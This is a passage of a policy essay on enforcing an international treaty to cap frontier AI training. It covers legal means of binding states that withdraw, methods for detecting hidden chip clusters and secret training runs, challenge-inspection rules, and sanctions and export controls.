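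Past cases support the top row. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it stayed in and ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons in secret as members of the NPT, which also had a three-month exit. The United States accused Russia of secretly violating the INF Treaty while still a party to it, though Russia denied this. In each case a lawful exit was available, but using it would have alerted the other parties, so an easy exit does little to prevent secret breaches.

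There is much less evidence that making exit hard causes secret breaches, because arms treaties have almost never made it hard. The nearest test is the mine ban treaty's rule that a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal. The rule prevented Ukraine, which was under invasion, from withdrawing, while its neighbours at peace could. In July 2025 Ukraine openly announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead, although the treaty does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected.

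An AI treaty's drafters could therefore make exit fairly easy at first and harder as inspections improved. In the first few years, when detection was weakest, a dismantling duty would deter few cheats and might keep a needed state from signing. Once inspectors had shown that they could find hidden chips, the same duty would keep more states in the treaty. Each party would have to agree in advance that the harder terms would take effect when the inspectors met a stated test, because a government already thinking of leaving would never vote for them.

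## Binding states that do not consent or have left

Even a treaty with a strict exit clause does not bind a state that never joins, or one that serves out its notice period and leaves. But some rules of international law depend less on consent, and an AI agreement could use them to bind a state that refuses to sign or later withdraws.

### Customary law and the right to object

States create customary law when they consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The resulting rule also binds states that never signed anything, and a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by any customary rule with the same content. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, six months after the International Court of Justice advised that custom obliges every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the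 climate. The opinion is not itself binding, but a later court would find it hard to ignore.

A customary ban on superintelligence would be difficult to prove, because the main evidence would be that nobody has built one, and so far nobody can. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1996, when it advised the UN General Assembly on whether nuclear weapons were lawful. No state had used one in war since 1945, and the assembly had passed many resolutions condemning them. The court still found no general ban in customary law. Several powerful states relied on the threat of using the weapons, and states disagreed about whether this non-use reflected a legal duty or just good luck and deterrence.

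The court has also said that the practice behind a customary rule must include that of the states it specially affects. For a limit on frontier AI, those would be the United States and China.

Even if a rule forms, a state can escape it by objecting clearly while it is forming and continuing to object. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. In 1951 the International Court of Justice rejected a British claim that Norway had to follow a ten-mile limit when drawing boundaries across its bays, partly because Norway had always opposed the limit. The five permanent members of the Security Council did much the same in October 2018, when they declared that the new treaty banning nuclear weapons did not bind them and that they did not accept that it contributed to customary law.

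An American legal adviser could do this for AI by writing one paragraph a year. President Trump's 2026 speeches against global regulation already come close to such an objection, though an objection is stronger if it names the rule. A state must start objecting before the rule has formed, and any government with a frontier AI industry is likely to do so in time. More than 200 politicians and scientists called in 2025 for international "red lines" on AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged that they were unlikely to change governance much, largely because of American opposition.

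Customary international law can form quickly when powerful states want it. No government protested when the first Soviet satellite flew over its territory in 1957, and in 1963 the General Assembly unanimously declared that all states were free to explore outer space. But the space powers wanted that freedom, whereas a cap on AI would restrict what powerful states can do.

### Peremptory norms

A peremptory norm is a rule that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions. It binds even states that have persistently objected to it, and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed eight examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. It concluded that a norm must be accepted as peremptory by "a very large and representative majority" of states, but not by all of them.

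In principle, then, no single state could block a peremptory norm against superintelligence, but a majority that left out both states able to build it would be hard to call representative. Existing peremptory norms are not a substitute. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so a company that killed everyone by accident would not have committed it.

A new norm would probably take decades to become peremptory, meaning that it binds states without their consent. States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the International Court of Justice did not expressly call the ban on genocide peremptory until 2006, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Rwanda. Although the ban bound Rwanda without its consent, the court dismissed the case because Rwanda had not accepted its jurisdiction.

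Peremptory status also does little to restrain a great power that has decided to act. *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), an open letter on the legal-affairs website Just Security, called the American and Israeli attack on Iran that February a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. If the letter was right, one of the oldest universal rules failed to stop a permanent member of the Security Council, which could then veto any Council response.

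Another reason not to make a cap on training compute a peremptory norm is that states can change such a norm only by establishing a new one. That process is far too slow for a limit that better algorithms could make obsolete within a few years. A broad ban on building AI that humans cannot control would be a more sensible candidate.

### The argument that states already have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing law already requires states to reduce the danger. If they are right, nobody needs to wait for a new custom to form.

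Druzin and colleagues begin with the spread of the precautionary principle. Treaties on climate, chemicals, biotechnology and food safety contain versions of it, and European courts have applied it to public health. They conclude that it has become a general principle of international law that covers any uncertain but irreversible threat, including AI. They also argue that it requires governments to act, rather than merely allowing them to. Their best support for this is a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber advised that a state sponsoring deep-sea mining fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

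Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life, which they regard as customary law, so it would bind even a state that had joined no human-rights treaty. Courts and UN committees have interpreted it as a duty to protect people as well as a duty not to kill them. The duty to protect covers dangers from natural disasters and private companies, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangers that had not yet materialised, such as a reservoir close to people's homes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has advised that a state can be responsible for environmental harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. If all this applies to AI, a government with a frontier AI company on its territory must license and supervise the company's work, and owes this duty partly to foreigners.

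Each step is open to doubt, and Druzin and colleagues report many of the doubts themselves. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a panel of the same organisation found that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general or customary rule, and that no international court had settled the matter. In 2024 the law-of-the-sea tribunal went further and said that states "must" apply a precautionary approach, but it was discussing greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The case for precaution as binding law has therefore grown stronger for the environment, but it does not clearly extend to software.

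The right to life may also not cover threats as distant as the argument requires. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But in its 2022 decision the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. As long as experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, a government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people.

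The largest gap is that a duty to act does not oblige a state to accept a particular limit. States have considerable freedom to choose how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out. They think it would be logical to make developers prove that their systems are safe, since developers have most of the information, but acknowledge that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The United States and China could race to build superintelligence and still claim to have met their duty, the United States by citing its accord with the AI companies and China by citing its rules for AI services.

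Druzin and colleagues favour human-rights law partly because tribunals already exist to hear complaints. But those tribunals have little power over China and the United States, the two states that matter most. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States is a party but has not accepted the power of the covenant's committee to hear complaints from individuals.

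Britain is more exposed because it is subject to the European Court of Human Rights and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In April 2024 that court ruled that Switzerland had violated its residents' rights by doing too little about climate change, so a similar case about AI is conceivable. But on the same day it refused to hear complaints by young Portuguese people against more than 30 other governments, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The European court therefore takes a narrower view of harm across borders than the Inter-American court does. A successful case in Britain might also just encourage a company to move its most dangerous work to California.

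The argument is more useful for supporting a treaty than for replacing one. A government that restricted AI imports or chip sales could cite precaution against a trade complaint, since trade tribunals have accepted that a state may act in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. Lawyers could also show a reluctant parliament that a treaty would make the existing duty more precise.

Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo wrote in Just Security in January 2024 that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology without a new treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, responded in September to technology executives' warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts who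 write statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to cover AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements can influence what governments say the law is, but they could not create a cap that the United States and China rejected, because customary international law depends on what governments do and accept.

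### Security Council decisions

The Security Council can impose a new duty on every UN member in a single vote. Members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, which take priority over their other treaties. Joining the UN therefore counts as consenting in advance to rules a state may later dislike, whether or not it has joined an AI treaty.

The model for an AI rule is Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. Governments feared that terrorists would get weapons from smuggling networks such as that of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports. It binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it doesn't limit their own arsenals.

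A similar resolution could require every government to stop companies from training models above a cap. This would work well if a third state became able to train such models after the United States and China had agreed to hold back, because neither power would have to persuade each newly capable state to sign.

An AI resolution could not simply copy Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. Under that definition, a government could exempt a company by licensing it. The AI resolution would have to cover companies that have a government's permission, and preferably government laboratories too.

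The United States and China could use a Security Council resolution to bind all other states, but either could veto any attempt to bind it. France, Russia and Britain also have vetoes, so they would have to vote for the resolution or abstain, and Russia might demand something unrelated in return.

Once the Council adopts a resolution with no end date, the veto protects it, because the Council can repeal it only with another resolution, which any permanent member can block. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and the United States and Britain were able to keep most of them in place until 2003, long after other members wanted to loosen them. An American president who regretted an AI resolution could not repeal it without China's agreement. This is unusually strong protection against a single state, but it would also make the limits just as hard to repeal if they turned out to be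 a mistake.

A binding Security Council resolution does not guarantee that states will obey it. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and reverse its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea has tested five more weapons since. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A permanent member that ignored an AI resolution could also use its veto to block penalties against itself.

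Some governments also object to the Council making general laws. Pakistan, which held a Council seat in 2004, argued that 15 members should not legislate for the whole UN, though it eventually voted for Resolution 1540. These objections matter because the Council relies on national officials to carry out its rules, and a government that thinks a rule is illegitimate can pass the required law and never enforce it.

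### North Korea's attempt to leave the covenant on civil and political rights

Some treaties continue to bind a state that tries to leave. In August 1997 a UN human-rights body criticised North Korea, which announced within days that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

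The Human Rights Committee supported this view that October, for two main reasons. It reasoned that the drafters had let states withdraw from the covenant's optional complaints procedure, so they were very unlikely to have left out withdrawal from the covenant itself by accident. It also held that the rights belong to the people living in a country, and that a government cannot take them away by later deciding to withdraw. North Korea sent the committee its next report in 2000, and the UN still lists it as a party.

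The second reason would be hard to use for AI. A cap on training compute looks like an arms-control measure between governments, and arms-control treaties usually allow withdrawal. A court would probably look at what the treaty does, even if its drafters described the cap as protecting everyone's right to life. The drafters would do better to state plainly that no party may withdraw, if enough states would still join.

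North Korea's later conduct shows that being legally bound by a treaty may do little to restrain a state. In 2014 a UN inquiry found that its government was committing crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement and torture. The covenant gave other states firmer legal grounds to complain, but it did not make the government comply. Similarly, a state that trained a superintelligence while formally remaining party to an AI agreement would be no safer for its neighbours than one that had left.

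### The slow repeal of the Antarctic mining ban

A treaty can also allow exit but make it very slow. The best example is the 1991 Madrid Protocol, which prohibits mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. It was precautionary in much the same way as an AI limit would be, because governments adopted it before anyone had opened a mine there. An earlier agreement would have allowed regulated mining, but it never took effect because Australia and France refused to ratify it, and governments adopted the stricter Protocol instead.

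People often say that the ban expires in 2048. It has no expiry date. The states with decision-making rights in Antarctica can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol entered into force, any of them may call a conference to review it, but lifting the ban would still involve several steps:

1. A majority of the parties at the conference must adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had decision-making rights in 1991.
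2. Three-quarters of the current decision-making states must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
3. A binding system for regulating mining must already be in force.

Each of the 26 can therefore block repeal. The United States insisted that any party be allowed to leave, on two years' notice, if a change adopted by the conference has not entered into force after three years. The earliest a party could leave this way is about 2053.

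If the 50-year period were cut to ten, the same design would hold a member of an AI treaty for at least 15 years. A state could leave sooner only by openly breaking the treaty, and even after ten years it would need a majority to vote for a change before it could leave. The advantage over a flat ban on leaving is that a government can tell its parliament the commitment is not permanent.

The Antarctic ban has been easy to keep, though, because nobody has found a deposit there that would be profitable to mine under kilometres of ice. States would give up more each year by keeping an AI limit. The protocol also binds only its parties, so it offers no way to hold a state that hasn't consented.

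### Domestic laws against leaving alone

A country can make it harder for its own leaders to withdraw from a treaty. In December 2023 the US Congress barred the president from taking the country out of NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also barred spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI treaty, a new president could not lawfully withdraw simply by giving notice.

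It is uncertain whether such a law would hold. The US Constitution sets out how the country joins treaties but not how it leaves them. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding who had the power to end treaties. Congress later required 120 days' notice to lawmakers before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and Justice Department lawyers then concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. The NATO law is stricter, but no president has tested it.

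Courts elsewhere have been more willing to intervene. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice the next month. Britain's Supreme Court had ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament to begin leaving the European Union, and Parliament passed one within eight weeks. Domestic law can stop a leader from leaving a treaty against the legislature's wishes, but it does not protect the treaty when the legislature also wants to leave.

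A domestic lock would also restrain the two leading AI powers unequally. Under China's constitution, a committee of the legislature decides whether to end important treaties, but the Communist Party controls that committee. American negotiators might reasonably object that the lock would bind their president more tightly than Xi Jinping. But it would also make American promises more believable, and one of China's better reasons for caution is doubt about whether the next president will keep them.

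### What would hold an American president in 2033

Suppose the United States and China bring an AI treaty into force in 2028, and an American president who takes office in January 2033 wants to leave it.

| Route | In place by 2033? | What the president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Yes, if the Council adopts it alongside the treaty | Ignore it and veto any penalty, but not repeal it alone |
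| Antarctic-style exit clause | Yes, if it is in the treaty | Wait, or break the treaty openly |
| Act of Congress | Yes, if Congress passes one | Ask Congress to repeal it, or ignore it and hope the courts stay out |
| Human-rights ruling | Possibly, in Europe | Carry on, because it would not bind the United States |
| Customary rule | Probably not | Cite earlier American objections, or deny that the rule exists |
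| Peremptory norm | Almost certainly not | Carry on |

Governments could set up the first three within a few years. Each needs American consent at the start, and none can physically stop a president determined to withdraw. Together they would turn a quiet withdrawal into a public fight with Congress, the other permanent members of the Security Council and the treaty's parties, which might deter a president who was only mildly tempted. If a state refuses to join, the Security Council offers the only quick option, and only if that state isn't one of the five with a veto.

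Customary law would have made little progress by 2033. Five years of compliance would be almost no evidence that the parties thought the law bound them without the treaty, because the treaty already required them to comply. But Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until developers can build superintelligence safely. If that took 30 years, customary law might form in time to matter.

Drafters could help a customary rule form. In the Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, which suggests that it was one already. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise confirm that building uncontrollable AI is unlawful for every state. This wording would require little of them, but any government that wanted to be a persistent objector would then know to start objecting.

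## Detecting a secret breach in time

None of these legal ties would help if a state broke the agreement in secret and nobody noticed until the forbidden system was running. To be safe against a secret breach, an agreement has to satisfy

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Detection time and breakout time both start on the day the state decides to cheat, and response time starts on the day the others find out. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reasoned the same way. They limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. For AI, part of the breakout time is easy to calculate because it depends on how many chips the state has hidden.

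### How long a hidden cluster needs

An H100 training with 16-bit numbers performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly half its rated maximum. The length of a training run in seconds is therefore its total FLOP divided by (number of chips × 5 × 10^14).

| Hidden H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 63 years |
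| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training and calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They consider that impractically slow, so they allow sets of up to 16 chips outside monitored sites. But a state that secretly linked 63 of these sets would have about 1,000 chips and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

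The cap includes a margin of safety, so exceeding it would not necessarily produce superintelligence. If a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than six years.

Better algorithms shorten all of these times. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today, at the two rates of progress used earlier.

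| Chips and yearly progress | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips, threefold | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 54 days |
| 16 chips, sixfold | 4 years | 8 months | 40 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 chips, threefold | 23 days | 8 days | 2.6 days | 21 hours |
| 1,000 chips, sixfold | 23 days | 4 days | 15 hours | 2.6 hours |

A cheat with 16 chips could finish sooner by delaying the start of training. At the threefold rate, it could wait 16 months, train for 11, and finish in a little over two years instead of four. At the sixfold rate, the best plan takes about 20 months in total. The four-year figure therefore holds only if the ban on research works.

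### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start by finding out where the chips are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 chips, with locations and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

New chips are fairly easy to track because the supply chain is concentrated. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. China's growing domestic chip industry is the main complication.

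Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

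The schedule also leaves enough time for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips to complete five runs of 10^24 FLOP before the first registers are due. An appendix to the draft would have the largest clusters monitored from the first day and those above 1,000 chips by the tenth, but it allows two years to find the smallest, which doesn't fit the 120-day deadline.

A complete register would show a rival where a country keeps its computing power, including its military's, and could serve as a list of targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in 1991, when they agreed to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

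### Checking what declared chips are doing

Most registered chips would stay in declared data centres, where inspectors and cameras could check that nobody removed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests also inspecting building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. But an inspector standing beside a chip can't see whether it is running an old model for customers, which the treaty allows, or training a new one.

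A simple precaution is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would allow inference but prevent training. This reveals almost nothing about what the chips are computing, but it would fail if researchers found ways to train over slow connections.

Inspectors could also look for secret training by measuring the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A detector that had learned only from the permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the training samples, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with ordinary inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically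 within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results, but the detector depends on an honest reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the "permitted" work, the detector can later miss the same training, and inspectors would see no sign that it had failed. False alarms might also be a problem. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre had its own detector with that error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could probably discard most of them, since large training runs use many chips at once.

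Recomputation gives more detail. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors record some of the network traffic, and a machine that both sides trust repeats a sample of the work to check whether the results match. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup, Lucid Computing, has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its failures as well as its successes.

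The trusted machine would have to handle model weights and customers' data, which companies guard closely. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes disconnecting the machine from outside networks and wiping its memory. An essay in Lawfare suggests using cryptography to let one side prove it ran the agreed code on its private data while the other sees only the result.

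Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which proves that a particular model produced a particular response. The proof does not show what else the operator's chips were doing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that inspectors would also need to account for undeclared computation. Lui warns against focusing mostly on verifying that chips do only inference, because that would support a complete halt to training but not a treaty that permits some of it. Checking permitted training is harder, and Scher and colleagues' plan to supervise mid-sized runs depends on it.

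### Searching for undeclared sites

The search for a secret data centre would probably begin with satellites, which can observe a country without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

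Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They concede that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state hid its sites, nobody could rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

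More efficient chips would make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s after three years.

Electricity records could help where the power company cooperates, and checking them is less intrusive than an inspection. But a cryptocurrency mine or a factory can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and a state can generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. For an underground site, seismic sensors might pick up vibration from the cooling system, but only if someone already knew roughly where to put them.

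Smaller clusters may therefore be discovered only if someone reports them. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans retaliation against whistleblowers, voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, and offers their families asylum. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 87% over a year but only 12% over 23 days. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful against a state that has to spend months buying chips and fitting out a building than against one that hid a finished cluster before the treaty began.

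People can keep a secret for a long time out of loyalty or fear. The main organisation in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s, but Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. AI agents that do the work of engineers would also reduce the number of people who could reveal a breach.

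Inspectors could also interview researchers. However, the draft lets the researcher's government supervise the interview, which might keep a frightened witness quiet. An honest researcher might have to disclose trade secrets to show that a project was harmless. Interviews matter most for the ban on research, because breaking it leaves little physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, ranked by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

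### What was ready by the end of 2026

| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registers, inspectors and cameras | Nuclear and chemical inspectors already use them |
| Switching chips off and guarding them | Possible now |
| Satellite search | Works now for large sites that nobody has hidden |
| Sensing electric current | Successful experiment |
| Recomputing declared work | Small pilot |
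| Cryptographic proof of inference | Early system |
| Checking large permitted training runs | Mostly designs |
| Controls inside chips that a state can't defeat | Designs, perhaps two to five years from completion |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A treaty that began sooner would have to be cruder. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. David is not an expert, but the draft by Scher and colleagues is consistent with this view, since it requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors can't adequately check. People would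 then lose the access to existing models that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

The pilots are also a long way from a test between rival governments. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods before relying on them. AI has had no equivalent. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust equipment that only Americans and Europeans had designed.

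Staffing would be another constraint. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also need frequent retraining, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

### Who can block a challenge inspection

When satellite images or a whistleblower point to a suspicious building, inspectors need to go inside. In arms-control treaties, a challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for the visit. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Moving 1,000 chips past them would be difficult, but someone could send a copy of the trained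 model over a network in minutes, so inspectors need to arrive before the training run ends.

The Executive Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, which is a serious fault in the design because either of its first members, the United States or China, could block an inspection of itself or of a friendly state. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The continuous checks at declared data centres don't need the Council's approval each time, so the veto protects undeclared sites, which a cheating government would most want to hide.

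One argument for the veto is that neither country may be willing to join if its rival can demand entry to any military building. Each would still have its own satellites and spies, and a refusal would arouse suspicion. But an honest government might also refuse, to protect secrets unrelated to AI, so the others couldn't be sure what a refusal meant.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the convention has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and members may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can vote. The inspected state may negotiate over what inspectors see, but it must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the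 country.

Drafters could adopt this rule even if the council had only two members. The suspected state couldn't vote, so its rival would decide alone, and each country would in effect have a right to inspect the other. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would keep either from using them endlessly to look for secrets. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union a similar right, at first with up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, but only at sites on an agreed list.

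The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in. An AI treaty would need a different rule, because logging them off could hide the activity inspectors came to find.

A right to inspect may still go unused. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, despite serious accusations of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Even so, the chemical rule has a clear advantage over the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a state that turned inspectors away would be openly breaking the treaty rather than lawfully using a veto.

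The annual limit on inspections also matters. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 200 similar buildings, 20 inspections would give only a 10% chance of finding the right one. Negotiators have failed to agree on such limits before. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

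Suppose China has hidden 1,000 H100s and starts a run of 10^24 FLOP, which will take 23 days. On day 5 an engineer tells the United States where the chips are, and on day 6 it requests an inspection. Under the consensus rule, China refuses and finishes the run. Under the chemical convention's rule and timetable, inspectors could be inside by about day 13, which leaves ten days to respond. If drafters combined that rule with the 24-hour deadline that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could be inside by about day 8. But after a year in which algorithms became six times as efficient, a cluster of the same size could match that run in under four days, finishing before the engineer's report on day 5.

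## Making departure costly or ineffective

If inspectors found a hidden Chinese training run on day 13, the United States would have ten days to stop it. A party that withdrew openly would give more warning, but the others would still have to decide what to do. Most of the measures open to them need a new decision by governments that will bear some of the burden, though a few would take effect automatically.

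The difference matters because a state thinking of leaving will discount any penalty by the chance that nobody imposes it. In the earlier game between two capable states, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% gains 3.8 by racing instead of holding back when its rival holds back. A penalty slightly larger than 3.8 would deter it if the penalty were certain. If the government saw only a one in four chance that the others would impose the penalty, it would have to exceed 15, which is more than the prize for winning.

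Even a penalty that is sure to be imposed might not deter a state from leaving. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks very large today could be trivial to a state that already had powerful AI. Penalties therefore have to take effect before the forbidden system is ready.

### Sanctions, trade bans and chip controls

The UN Security Council first sanctioned North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006, but the sanctions became severe only in 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped oil imports. North Korea's official exports fell by about 86% in 2018. The country kept its weapons and has found sources of income that the sanctions don't block. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025.

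Sanctions achieved more in Iran. American and European measures roughly halved its oil exports in 2012, and in 2015 it agreed to the nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. A government under sanctions has little reason to give anything up unless it believes the sanctions will then end.

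The Iran deal also included a procedure, known as snapback, that prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Any of the main participants could declare Iran seriously in breach. The UN's old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

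An AI treaty could copy snapback so that no single great power could block sanctions against itself or an ally. But governments would still have to carry out the sanctions, and 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 23 days, before snapback's 30-day waiting period ended.

The most promising trade measure for AI is refusing to sell chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, and export controls were among the few enforcement tools that governments could use immediately. Ansari cites an assessment that American controls have mostly kept the best chips from spreading, despite smuggling through third countries. The controls depend on a few companies continuing to dominate chip production.

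A ban on new chips leaves a state with the chips it already has, so Scher and colleagues want a departing state to surrender its clusters. A state that kept 100,000 H100s could finish its training run before the lack of new chips slowed it down. With only 1,000, the run would take more than six years, so export controls could determine whether the state succeeded.

### What bombing achieved in Iraq and Iran

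Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. Iraq then turned to secret uranium enrichment, and its nuclear programme grew. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. After the war, UN inspectors found more than 20 and dismantled the programme.

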